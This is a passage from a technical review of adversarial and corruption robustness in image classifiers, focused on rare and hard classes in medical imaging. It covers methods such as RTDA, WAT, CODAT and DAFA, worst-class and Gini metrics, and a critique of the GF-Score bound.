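Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combine both kinds of training in a method called RTDA. For each image $x$ they produce an attacked version $x'$ and a version $g(x)$ with ordinary random changes, then minimise

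$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(f(x'),y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}}\big(f(x),\,f(g(x)),\,f(x')\big).$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss on the attacked image. The other term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows when the predictions for the three versions differ. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, applied the classification loss to the clean image instead, which made it weaker against attacks.

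They tested RTDA on three kinds of image:

- **Chest X-rays** (6,432 images of COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy lungs). Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate under strong attacks. But RTDA was the only method that combined high robustness to attack with reliable probabilities on both clean and high-contrast images.
- **Mammograms** (9,173 images, with or without cancer). RTDA was the most accurate method under all but the strongest attacks.
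- **Lung ultrasound** (3,119 frames from 195 videos). RTDA never beat adversarial training under attack and gave up some clean accuracy. It still stayed above 70% under the strongest attack, where RobustAugMix fell to about 30%.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured how reliable the probabilities were with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Their evidence on realistic faults is narrow, because the only fault they tested was a change in contrast and RTDA had trained on such changes. In Di Salvo and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of training on faults more than halved when the test used faults not seen in training. The three datasets also have only two or three classes each, and the published results are not broken down by class.

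### Compressed models

A clinic may also use a classifier compressed to fit a cheap or portable device. Compression leaves the image unchanged but can still alter the diagnosis. The pruning study by Holste and colleagues has the most direct evidence on rare classes. They trained 30 networks on each of two chest X-ray collections and removed between 5% and 95% of the weights, in steps of 5%. For each finding, they tracked how much of the original average precision remained.

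Rare findings tended to lose average precision earlier, and they also lost more of it in the end. With 95% of the weights removed, the rank correlation between a finding's frequency and its relative change in average precision was 0.75 on both collections.

Frequency was not the only predictor of decline. Findings that often appear in the same X-ray declined in similar ways, even when one was much rarer than the other. For example, based on frequency alone, the curves for emphysema and pneumomediastinum (air trapped between the lungs) should have differed by about 0.58 on the study's scale, but they differed by 0.18. One possible reason is that the network recognises the rarer finding partly by signs of the more common one, which survive pruning better.

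Holste and colleagues also identified the 5% of NIH test images on which the predictions of the original and heavily pruned networks differed most. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common among these images as among the rest, and X-rays with four or more findings were 3.2 times as common. Six radiologists rated 120 of these high-disagreement images and 120 others. They rated the high-disagreement images slightly lower for quality (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5) and found them somewhat harder to diagnose, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study tested only one type of network and one simple pruning method, so other forms of compression might affect rare findings differently.

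### The dispute over attacks

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao argue that worst-case attacks may not represent medical practice. To run PGD, an attacker needs the network's weights, a reason to cheat and a way to insert the altered image, whereas an unsteady hand is enough to blur an image.

Attack tests can also be so severe that they hardly help a hospital choose between models. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained four small networks on 50 images per class from seven datasets. Their preferred network, ZACH-ViT, kept 92% of its clean performance under five kinds of image fault but only 18% under the PGD attack. On DermaMNIST its macro-F1, a score that weights all classes equally, was 0.301 on clean images, 0.272 with faults and 0.074 under PGD. None of the other three networks scored higher under PGD on that dataset, so none of the four would be usable under that attack.

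Defenders of worst-case testing reply that billing fraud gives people in healthcare a motive to attack classifiers. How often attacks have happened so far may also be a poor guide, since there is little to gain from fooling a classifier until payments depend on it. Neither side has good data. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero give no figures for how often faults or attacks occur, and the best-known argument for the fraud motive relies on plausible scenarios.

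Random tests can also miss rare failures. If one in 1,000 random changes makes a model misread an image, 100 random trials will miss the problem about 90% of the time. This may be acceptable when the faults are accidental, but an attacker needs to find only one such change.

Even for accidental faults, the tester has to know how likely each one is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that this is rarely the case, and that a wrong guess can make a model look safer than it is. They propose searching a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible fault distributions for the one that hurts the model most:

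$$\text{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}} P_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

They prove that, averaged over images, this score lies between adversarial and probabilistic robustness:

$$\text{AR} \le \text{NPPR} \le \text{PR}.$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every possible distribution, including one that always produces the same worst change, the score equals adversarial robustness. The less a tester knows about the image faults at a clinic, the closer the appropriate test is to an adversarial attack.

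The choice of test should therefore depend on how a hospital uses the classifier. Realistic faults seem the more urgent test if the classifier only advises a doctor who gains nothing from a wrong answer, but attack tests are also needed if an insurer pays according to its output. Fault tests would still be useful against fraud, because someone without access to the weights could blur or darken a photograph until the classifier's answer changed.

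### Results class by class

Few corruption studies publish results for each class, and the MedMNIST-C results above are all averages. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* (Vijayan, Veerapu and Nisha, 2026) is an exception in medicine. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for eight retinal conditions under noise and blur, and finds little overall loss. But each condition had 2,300 training images, so there was no tail class, and the training data included blurred images.

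The best evidence that image faults hurt tail classes more than head classes is indirect. *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (2023) describes a ResNet-18 that recognised its training images well in both groups. As the researchers added noise to the network's internal features, accuracy fell earlier and faster on the tail classes. Feature noise is not the same as an image fault, but the result suggests that smaller disturbances are enough to cause errors in tail classes.

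An attack test may not identify the class most at risk from ordinary faults, as results on everyday photographs also show. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that cats were the most vulnerable class under attack, but dogs were under most natural faults. With Gaussian noise, accuracy was far higher on frogs than on any other class, because the network also labelled many other images as frogs. Noise that pushed a skin classifier towards "nevus" could likewise raise nevus recall while making the classifier miss more melanomas, so a useful table would show precision as well as recall.

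Researchers could produce such a table for DermaMNIST without collecting new images, since MedMNIST-C already has 15 types of image fault for skin pictures, each at five severities. The dermatofibroma results would come from 1,725 corrupted pictures, but these would show at most 23 different lesions.

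## The view that a model should be judged by its weakest class

Researchers usually decide whether a classifier is good enough by averaging its results across classes. Critics would instead judge it by its weakest class. They argue that good results on one disease don't help a patient who has another, and that an attacker will target the class with the least protection.

The argument for judging a model by its weakest class applies to balanced averages too. Wang and colleagues proposed balanced robustness in 2025 because papers on long-tailed robustness still relied on plain accuracy. On DermaMNIST under AutoAttack, their method, TAET, reached a balanced robustness of 21.7%, compared with 15.1% for an older method, MART. A model that always answered "nevus" would score 14.3%, because no attack can change a constant answer and it would be right on one of the seven classes. A model could reach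 21.7% with 100% on nevi, 52% on one other class and zero on the remaining five.

Classes of equal size can still differ widely in robustness. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a network with standard adversarial training correctly classified 71.9% of attacked images of ships in CIFAR-10 but only 21.2% of those of cats, although the dataset has equally many of both.

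### Measuring the weakest class and the spread

Let $r_c$ be the recall on class $c$ after an attack, for $C$ classes. Balanced robustness is the average of these recalls, and worst-class robustness is the lowest:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} r_c, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_c r_c.$$

Two other measures describe how unequal the classes are. The gap is the difference between the best and the worst class, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, compares every pair of classes:

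$$\text{gap} = \max_c r_c - \min_c r_c, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} |r_i - r_j|}{2C^2\,\bar r}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all classes score the same and $(C-1)/C$ when all but one score 0. The table compares two made-up models with three classes each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores (%) | 60, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Balanced robustness | 30 | 30 |
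| Worst-class robustness | 0 | 30 |
| Gap | 60 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.44 | 0 |

For model A, the differences in the double sum add up to 240, and the denominator is $2 \times 9 \times 30 = 540$. The two models have the same balanced robustness, although model A leaves one class with no protection.

The gap and the Gini coefficient don't measure how high the scores are, so a model that scores 5% on every class gets a perfect 0 on both. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) reports an example on CIFAR-10. Of the training methods compared, cost-sensitive learning had by far the smallest variance between classes, but it was worse than the paper's own method both on average (41.6% vs. 47.6%) and on the weakest class (31.3% vs. 33.3%). A measure of inequality is therefore useful only alongside the worst-class score.

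### The GF-Score

Measuring $r_c$ means attacking every test image, which is slow and usually requires access to the network's weights. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates a score for each class without any attacks. It builds on *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which gives one score for the whole model.

The calculation starts with images of a known class, which can come from a test set or from a generator, a network that produces new images of a requested class. The classifier gives each image $x$ a probability $p_k(x)$ for every class $k$. If $y$ is the true class, the image's score is

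$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} p_k(x),\; 0\Big\}.$$

The score is the probability the classifier gives the right class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, multiplied by about 1.25. A melanoma image with a probability of 0.7 for melanoma and 0.2 for nevus gets $1.25 \times 0.5 = 0.63$. A misclassified image gets zero. Shah and colleagues interpret the score as a lower bound on the change needed to flip the classifier's answer. They measure this change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

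The next step averages the scores within each class:

$$\hat\Omega_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} g(x_i).$$

Shah and colleagues then calculate the worst-class score, the gap and the Gini coefficient from these class averages. They also calculate a penalised score, which is the mean over classes minus half the gap.

The method is fast because it runs each image through the classifier only once. Li, Chen and Ho measured 0.04 seconds per image for one large network, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack. The method also works on commercial products whose weights are secret. They tested six online services that guess a person's gender from a face, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. On the one service they also attacked, accuracy under attack was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without. A hospital could check a diagnostic product the same way if the product returns probabilities.

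### Results on 22 models

Shah and colleagues scored 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the weakest class was cats in 13 cases and dogs in the other four. The strongest class was cars in ten of the 17. The other five models classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Two of these had a worst-class score of 0.000, and the highest worst-class score among the five was 0.009.

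The ranking of the CIFAR-10 models by average score correlated with the leaderboard at 0.66. When Shah and colleagues rescaled the probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.87. They chose the setting for the rescaling by comparing the scores with the models' accuracy on unaltered images.

They also report that models with higher average scores tend to have larger gaps between classes, and see this as a conflict between robustness and fairness. Their own figures make this doubtful. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 models with the largest and smallest gaps.

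| | Augustin2020 | Wu2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 72.9% | 73.7% |
| Average score | 0.488 | 0.105 |
| Best class | 0.652 | 0.158 |
| Worst class | 0.218 | 0.047 |
| Gap | 0.435 | 0.111 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.142 | 0.194 |

Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest model, but its best class scores lower than Augustin2020's worst. The gap between Wu2020's classes is small because all its scores are low. The Gini coefficient, which takes the average into account, ranks Augustin2020 as fairer. Across the 17 models, those with high average scores mostly have low Gini coefficients, so the conflict between average score and fairness largely disappears under this measure.

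A more basic problem is that the score seems to depend heavily on how confident a model is, as well as on how hard it is to fool. The two models in the table are almost equally accurate under AutoAttack, yet one's average score is nearly five times the other's.

### How far the guarantee goes

The score can't be a guaranteed lower bound on the size of a successful attack, either for single images or for their average. Before a network turns its raw outputs into probabilities, its developers can divide them all by a constant, the temperature. This never changes which class comes first, so it can't change how large an attack has to be. But when Shah and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.1, the average score of the leading ImageNet model rose from 0.545 to 0.800. As the temperature approaches zero, every correctly classified image gets the maximum score of 1.25, including images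 that the model would misclassify after the slightest change.

The proof in *GREAT Score* adds the same change to every generated image and limits how far the average lead can fall, so it doesn't cover single images. A real attacker chooses a different change for each image, and the average can stay positive after the classifier's prediction has changed on many of them. The proof also relies on a theorem about shifting the generator's random inputs, whereas an attack shifts the finished image, and the guarantee seems to fail at this step.

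In practice, the scores were at least conservative on average: for all 17 CIFAR-10 models, the average score was below the average size of the changes that a strong attack needed. The GF-Score is a reasonable way to quickly find classes that should get a proper attack test, but it does not prove that a class is safe.

Even a valid bound of this kind would be too small to cover the usual test on skin images. An attack that shifts all 2,352 values of a DermaMNIST image by 8/255 has a size of $\sqrt{2352}\times 8/255 = 1.52$. The highest possible score is 1.25, so even a perfect score would not rule out that attack.

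Rare classes cause a further difficulty. Li, Chen and Ho acknowledge that their method needs a generator that approximates the real images well. For dermatofibroma, a generator would have to learn from about 80 photographs. If it produced only typical cases, the class would look more robust than it is, however many images the tester generated. Using the 23 real test images avoids this, but then the sample is too small. The error formula that Shah and colleagues give,

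$$|\hat\Omega_c - \Omega_c| \le \sqrt{\frac{\pi\,\log(2C/\delta)}{4n_c}},$$

allows an error of 0.07 with 1,000 images in each of ten classes, at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$). With seven classes and 23 images, it allows 0.44, which is about as large as the scores themselves. Shah and colleagues did not test the method on medical images or on models trained on long-tailed data.

### Training for the worst class

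If the weakest class decides whether a model is acceptable, developers can train for that class directly. Li and Liu's method, WAT (worst-class adversarial training), replaces the average loss with

$$\min_f \max_k R_k(f),$$

where $R_k$ is the loss on attacked images of class $k$. Training only on the class that is currently worst would make the network jump from one class to another, so WAT gives every class a weight that depends on its past losses. After each pass through the data, it measures the loss $L_k$ on a validation set and sets

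$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t} L_k(f^t)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all passes so far. If one class has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 1 in every pass, then with $\eta = 0.1$ the weaker class has 2.7 times the weight after ten passes and 20 times the weight after 30. WAT also includes the overall loss in this competition as if it were one more class, which helps to protect the average.

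Zhi and colleagues argue that such weights are a rule of thumb. Their method, class-optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), looks for the class weights that would make the loss highest, but only among weights that stay fairly close to equal. The parameter $\eta$ here limits the distance from equal weights. The solution has a simple form: training minimises

$$\bar R + \sqrt{\eta\,\text{Var}(R)},$$

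the mean of the class losses plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose six of seven classes have a loss of 1 and the seventh has a loss of 3. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weak class gets 39% of the weight instead of 14%, and each of the others gets 10%.

The formula can also produce negative weights. If nevus had a loss of 1 and the other six classes had a loss of 3, nevus would get a weight of about −10%, and training would make the network worse at recognising moles. TAET's deviation term has the same problem.

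The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

| Study | Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| Li and Liu | Cost-sensitive learning | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| Li and Liu | WAT | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| Zhi and colleagues | Standard adversarial training | 47.0 | 18.8 |
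| Zhi and colleagues | TRADES | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| Zhi and colleagues | WAT | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| Zhi and colleagues | CODAT | 46.6 | 32.3 |

WAT raised worst-class accuracy by 8.4 points over TRADES and lowered the average by 2.6. CODAT's average was only 0.4 points below that of standard adversarial training but 2.9 points below that of TRADES, and its accuracy on clean images was 80.6%, compared with 83.8% for standard training. CODAT's lead over WAT is not very convincing, because the two studies' worst-class results for TRADES differ by 2.8 points, twice that lead.

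Developers can choose how much average robustness to give up to improve the worst class. When Li and Liu raised $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, the worst class rose from 22.6% to 31.1% and the average fell from 47.7% to 44.0%. This trade-off may be avoidable, though. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) split CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and reports a training method that made both groups more robust.

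Reweighting has done much less for classes whose accuracy starts close to zero. On CIFAR-100, Zhi and colleagues raised the worst class's accuracy from 1% to 2%, which is one more correctly classified image out of the 100 test images in that class.

Both methods were developed on balanced sets of everyday photographs. On DermaMNIST, WAT would have to set the weight for dermatofibroma from about 12 validation images, and a few unusual images could push that weight up for the rest of training.

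### Noise and clinical cost

Statisticians have good reason to distrust the lowest class score, because it tends to come from whichever class had the unluckiest test images. Suppose a model is exactly 30% robust on each of seven classes, and each class has 23 test images. The lowest of the seven results will average about 18%, although no class is weaker than any other, and with more classes it would average even less.

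The same noise inflates measures of inequality. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows, by proof for several measures and by simulation for others, that the usual estimates of differences between groups are too high on average. For the variance between groups there is a standard correction, which *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes. It subtracts the average squared standard error $\hat\sigma_k^2$ of the $K$ group results $Y_k$:

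$$\hat M = \max\Big(0,\; \text{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat\sigma_k^2\Big).$$

In the example this would remove most of the apparent variation. It doesn't repair the minimum.

Another objection is that the weakest class may not be the one that matters most. A classifier that mistakes dermatofibromas for other benign growths does little harm. If training for the worst class raised dermatofibroma recall by five points but lowered melanoma recall by two, the worst-class score could rise while the model became more dangerous. Like balanced accuracy, the worst-class score treats all classes as equally important. A sensible fix is to ask doctors to set a minimum recall for each diagnosis, then judge the model by the class that falls furthest below its minimum. This still prevents one class from making up for another, but someone has to decide how many missed melanomas are acceptable.

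### Hidden stratification

The patients a model serves worst may be a subgroup within a class. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) coined the term "hidden stratification" for labels that combine visibly different kinds of case. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, and a model can fail on one kind while its score for the whole label stays high.

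Supporters of this view find their clearest example in pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing a model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem, and the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

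In a less extreme case, a model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed only about four of the subtle fractures, so estimates for finer groups quickly become noisy again.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they may overlook one. A radiologist can search the errors for patterns, as in the pneumothorax case, but may not notice a rare one. Software can also group images by the network's internal features. This worked fairly well on the pneumothorax cases, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate the subtypes.

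*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why such grouping can fail. Training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine recorded the image, so the features may not capture these differences even when they cause errors. Hospital records often omit them too. These gaps also limit worst-group training, which applies the idea behind WAT to groups of patients. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such methods generally assume developers know the groups or can approximate them.

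Supporters of the worst-class view see hidden stratification as a reason to test known subtypes separately, as well as whole classes. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate results by medical characteristics, patient demographics and scanner. HAM10000 would be a natural place to start, since one of its seven classes combines actinic keratosis with Bowen's disease.

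### Images with several findings

The measures above assume that every image has one correct label, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' chest X-rays can have several of 14 labels. The simplest extension treats each finding as a separate yes-or-no question. For finding $k$, a tester attacks the images and records the sensitivity $s_k$ on X-rays with the finding and the specificity $t_k$ on X-rays without it. The two must stay separate because a model that never reports a rare finding would have perfect specificity for that finding under any attack. The worst-finding score is $\min_k s_k$, reported with the lowest $t_k$. The gap and Gini coefficient are calculated as before.

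The finding with the lowest average precision would often be the rarest one, whether or not the attack did much damage. The share of its original average precision that each finding keeps after the attack is more informative, as in Holste and colleagues' pruning study. If an attack lowers the average precision of a common finding from 0.60 to 0.45 and that of a rare one from 0.10 to 0.05, the common finding keeps 75% of its value and the rare one keeps 50%.

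The tester also has to specify the attacker's goal. Hiding one finding may take a much smaller change to the image than hiding all of them, and an attack on the total loss may mostly affect the common findings and barely change the rare ones. To measure the worst case for a rare finding, the tester has to attack that finding directly. Doing this for every finding in these X-rays takes 14 separate attacks.

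For each finding, the GF-Score could use the lead of "present" over "absent" instead of the lead over the next class. An X-ray with three findings would then count towards three class averages, so the class scores would no longer add up to the model's overall score as they do with single labels.

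## Is a class weak because it is rare or because it is hard?

A worst-class score shows which class is weak but not why, and the training methods in earlier sections assume different causes. Balanced softmax and RobustLT correct for class size, which makes sense if a class is weak because it is rare. TAET and WAT use each class's loss, so they also help a class that has plenty of images but looks like another one. Correcting for class size should make the classes about equally strong if rarity is the main cause. It won't be enough if the main cause is resemblance, because some melanomas will still be hard to distinguish from moles.

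### Weak classes in balanced data

Researchers can rule out rarity by training on the same number of images from every class. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. After ordinary training, average accuracy was 92.9% and the weakest class, cats, was about 9 points lower. After adversarial training, average accuracy on clean images was 78.9% and the weakest class was about 30 points lower. Under attack, the gap was more than 30 points.

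The weakness seems to come from the images rather than from any particular network. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class was above or below the average in several network designs. The patterns were nearly the same across designs, with a cosine similarity above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means identical. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate schedule made even less difference. This agrees with the GF-Score results, in which cats or dogs were the weakest class in all 17 CIFAR-10 models.

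The networks also tended to confuse classes that resemble each other. They misclassified cats as dogs about as often as dogs as cats. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups, they often confused classes within the "people" group but almost never misclassified a person as a reptile.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, that such gaps are absent without adversarial training, so the attacks must cause them by shifting the balance between classes during training. The 9-point gap after ordinary training counts against this. Attacks clearly widen the gap, but they aren't its only cause.

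Benz and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adjusting class weights after each pass through the data, raising the weight of every class below the average and lowering the others. This roughly halved the gap under attack, to 15 points. But accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the lower average.

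### Resemblance between classes

The most direct way to test whether a class is weak because it resembles other classes is to keep its images the same and change the other classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the weakest class among the animals and the strongest among the vehicles. Both classifiers used the same cat images, so neither the number nor the quality of those images can explain the difference.

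Lee and colleagues also prove a related result in a simple model. It has two equally common classes, and each image consists of $d$ numbers. The harder class is more varied, with a standard deviation of $\sigma > 1$, compared with 1 for the easier class. An attacker can shift each number by up to $\epsilon$. Let $g$ be half the distance between the class averages in each number, minus $\epsilon$. For the best robust classifier, the harder class's error rate under attack is

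$$\Phi\left(-A g + \sqrt{\frac{A^2 g^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\ln\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}}\right), \qquad A = \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}.$$

With $d = 4$, $\sigma = 2$ and class averages 2 apart, the error rates without an attack are 12.1% for the harder class and 4.8% for the easier one. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ raises them to 35.2% and 10.8%, so the gap grows from 7 to 24 percentage points. If the averages are 3 apart, the error rates under the same attack are 12.1% and 4.8%, the same as without an attack when the averages are 2 apart. In this model, an attack has the same effect as moving the classes closer together, which would explain why adversarial training widens existing gaps.

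In the model, closeness only magnifies a difference between two classes. The two are always equally far from each other, so if their variation were equal, their error rates would be too. Across CIFAR-10 as a whole, Lee and colleagues found that classes closer to the others had lower robust accuracy, while variation within a class had no clear relationship with it. However, they measured distance in the features of a trained network, so a small distance could partly result from the network's failure to separate two classes. The experiment with cats doesn't have this problem.

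Their training method, DAFA, takes weight from a hard class's easier neighbours and gives it to the hard class. If $p_i(j)$ is the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$, the harder class $i$ gains

$$\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$$

from each easier class $j$, which loses the same amount. Suppose attacked cats get a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", while attacked dogs get 0.50 for "dog". With $\lambda = 1$, the weight for cats rises by 0.125 and the weight for dogs falls by 0.125. Trucks lose almost nothing, because the network rarely takes a cat for a truck. The weights scale both the loss and the perturbation budget.

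On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised the worst class's accuracy under a strong attack from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.1%. In the same comparison, WAT reached 28.6% on the worst class and 46.3% on average. Knowing which classes resemble each other therefore made it possible to improve the worst class with a much smaller loss of average accuracy. All of these experiments used balanced sets of everyday photographs.

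Cats were also the class that stayed weak despite its size in the TAET experiments of Wang and colleagues. At an imbalance ratio of 10, cats are the fourth-largest class in CIFAR-10-LT, with about 2,300 training images. But Wu and colleagues found that cats did better in their long-tailed dataset than in the balanced original, even with only about a quarter as many cat images. They attribute this to the network's bias towards larger classes, which helped cats against the six smaller ones. Cats were probably weak again in the TAET experiments because the model used balanced softmax, which removes much of this bias.

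### Small share or few images

A tail class makes up a small share of the training set, which biases the network against it, and it also gives the network few images to learn from. Logit adjustment can correct only the bias. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing three versions of CIFAR-10.

| Training set | Total images | Largest class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
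| Full | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Small and balanced | about 14,000 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |
| Long-tailed | about 14,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

Recall was lower on every class with the small balanced set than with the full set, so a general shortage of images hurts all classes. The head classes were more robust with the long-tailed set than with the small balanced one. The largest class had 5,000 images in both the full and the long-tailed set, so its advantage must have come from its larger share of the images. Wu and colleagues conclude that removing the bias towards head classes is crucial for protecting the tail classes.

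The experiment is less informative about the tail, because both the smallest class's share of the data and its number of images changed. It had 100 images in the long-tailed set and about 1,400 in the small balanced one. A training set with 100 images of every class would have shown how much of the loss came from the lack of images alone.

Their results at different imbalance ratios suggest that it was a large part. When the ratio rose from 10 to 100, standard adversarial training lost 22.7 points of clean accuracy and 9.5 points under AutoAttack. RoBal, their rebalancing method, lost 13.1 and 9.9 points. Rebalancing thus prevented much of the loss on clean images but none of the loss under attack. The total number of training images also fell, from about 20,400 to 12,400, and adjusting for class frequency cannot replace missing images.

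Older work on ordinary classification also suggests that classes are weak because they have too few images. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) studied photographs of similar-looking categories. When each class had enough training images, adding more classes hardly reduced accuracy. But adding images of head classes did little or nothing for the tail classes, and the average error on their largest long-tailed dataset was 48.6% despite its 550,692 images. The similarity between categories was therefore manageable with enough data, at least on unaltered images.

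### Reweighting when classes overlap

Rarity and resemblance can also worsen each other's effects. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on 5,000 images of each of five CIFAR-10 classes (the head classes) and 50 images of each of the other five (the tail classes). After ordinary training, clean accuracy was about twice as high on the head classes as on the tail classes. After adversarial training, it was about 16 times as high, and it was zero on three of the tail classes.

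They then tried reweighting to fix the imbalance in a simpler task, with 5,000 cat images and 50 horse images. Without reweighting, the adversarially trained network labelled everything "cat". When each horse image counted 150 times as much as a cat image, accuracy under attack rose from zero to about 50% on horses but fell from 100% to about 50% on cats. The average stayed at 50%, no better than always answering "cat". With ordinary training, large weights for horses only slightly reduced accuracy on cats.

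Wang, Li and colleagues explain this by how well the network separates the classes. Suppose each image is a single number, which averages $+\eta$ in the head class and $-\eta$ in the tail class, with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $K$ head images for every tail image, and each tail image has a weight of $\rho$. The best threshold between the classes is then

$$b = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\,\ln\frac{\rho}{K}.$$

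Without reweighting, $\rho = 1$ and the threshold lies on the tail class's side of the midpoint. Its distance from the midpoint depends on the imbalance and on the separability, $\eta/\sigma^2$. When the classes overlap, the classifier relies more on the class frequencies, as in Cho and colleagues' model. The next table gives the error rates for $K = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| | Tail error | Head error |
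|---|---|---|
| Well separated ($\eta = 2$), no reweighting | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| Well separated, reweighted ($\rho = 100$) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Overlapping ($\eta = 0.5$), no reweighting | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Overlapping, reweighted ($\rho = 100$) | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Reweighting lowers the head class's score by about 2 points when the classes are well separated and by 31 when they overlap, because it moves the threshold without reducing the overlap. Plots of the networks' features showed the same difference, where cats and horses formed separate clusters after ordinary training but were mixed together after adversarial training.

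The results on all ten classes show that the number of images also matters. The table gives percent accuracy under a PGD attack. In the "gradual" set, class sizes shrink step by step, while the other two sets each have only two class sizes. The reweighting uses the effective numbers from class-balanced loss.

| Training set | Images per tail class | Loss | Head | Tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
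| Two sizes, ratio 10 | 500 | Ordinary | 59.7 | 14.2 | 37.0 |
| | | Reweighted | 40.5 | 42.2 | 41.3 |
| Gradual, ratio 100 | 50 to about 390 | Ordinary | 47.7 | 6.2 | 26.9 |
| | | Reweighted | 31.5 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two sizes, ratio 100 | 50 | Ordinary | 59.2 | 1.6 | 30.4 |
| | | Reweighted | 40.8 | 10.3 | 25.6 |

Reweighting lowered the head classes' scores by 16 to 19 points in every case. It raised the tail classes' scores by 28 points when they had 500 images each but only 9 points when they had 50. The same five classes formed the tail each time, so their resemblance to other classes can't explain why the gain shrank. It probably shrank because 50 images are too few to learn from, however heavily they are weighted.

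Wang, Li and colleagues' method, SRAT, adds a loss that pulls attacked images of the same class together in the network's features and pushes different classes apart. In the hardest of the three cases, it raised average robust accuracy to 33.5%, from 31.4% with the same reweighting and LDAM margins alone. But on photographs of house numbers, SRAT was slightly worse than that combination in three of four tests. Better separation seems to help somewhat, though the margins may already provide much of it.

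### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

HAM10000 contains both a rare class and a hard one. Vascular lesions are rare, with 142 images, but they are often red or purple and stand out among brown lesions. Melanoma has 1,113 images but can look very much like an ordinary mole. Recall should be lower for vascular lesions if rarity matters more than resemblance, and lower for melanoma if it matters less.

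The TAET paper compares training methods on each DermaMNIST class. TAET did better than the other methods on melanoma, while the results for vascular lesions varied widely under all of them. The test set has only about 28 images of vascular lesions, so if true recall were 50%, chance alone would give a standard error of more than nine points. These results therefore can't show whether the class is weak because it is rare or because it is hard.

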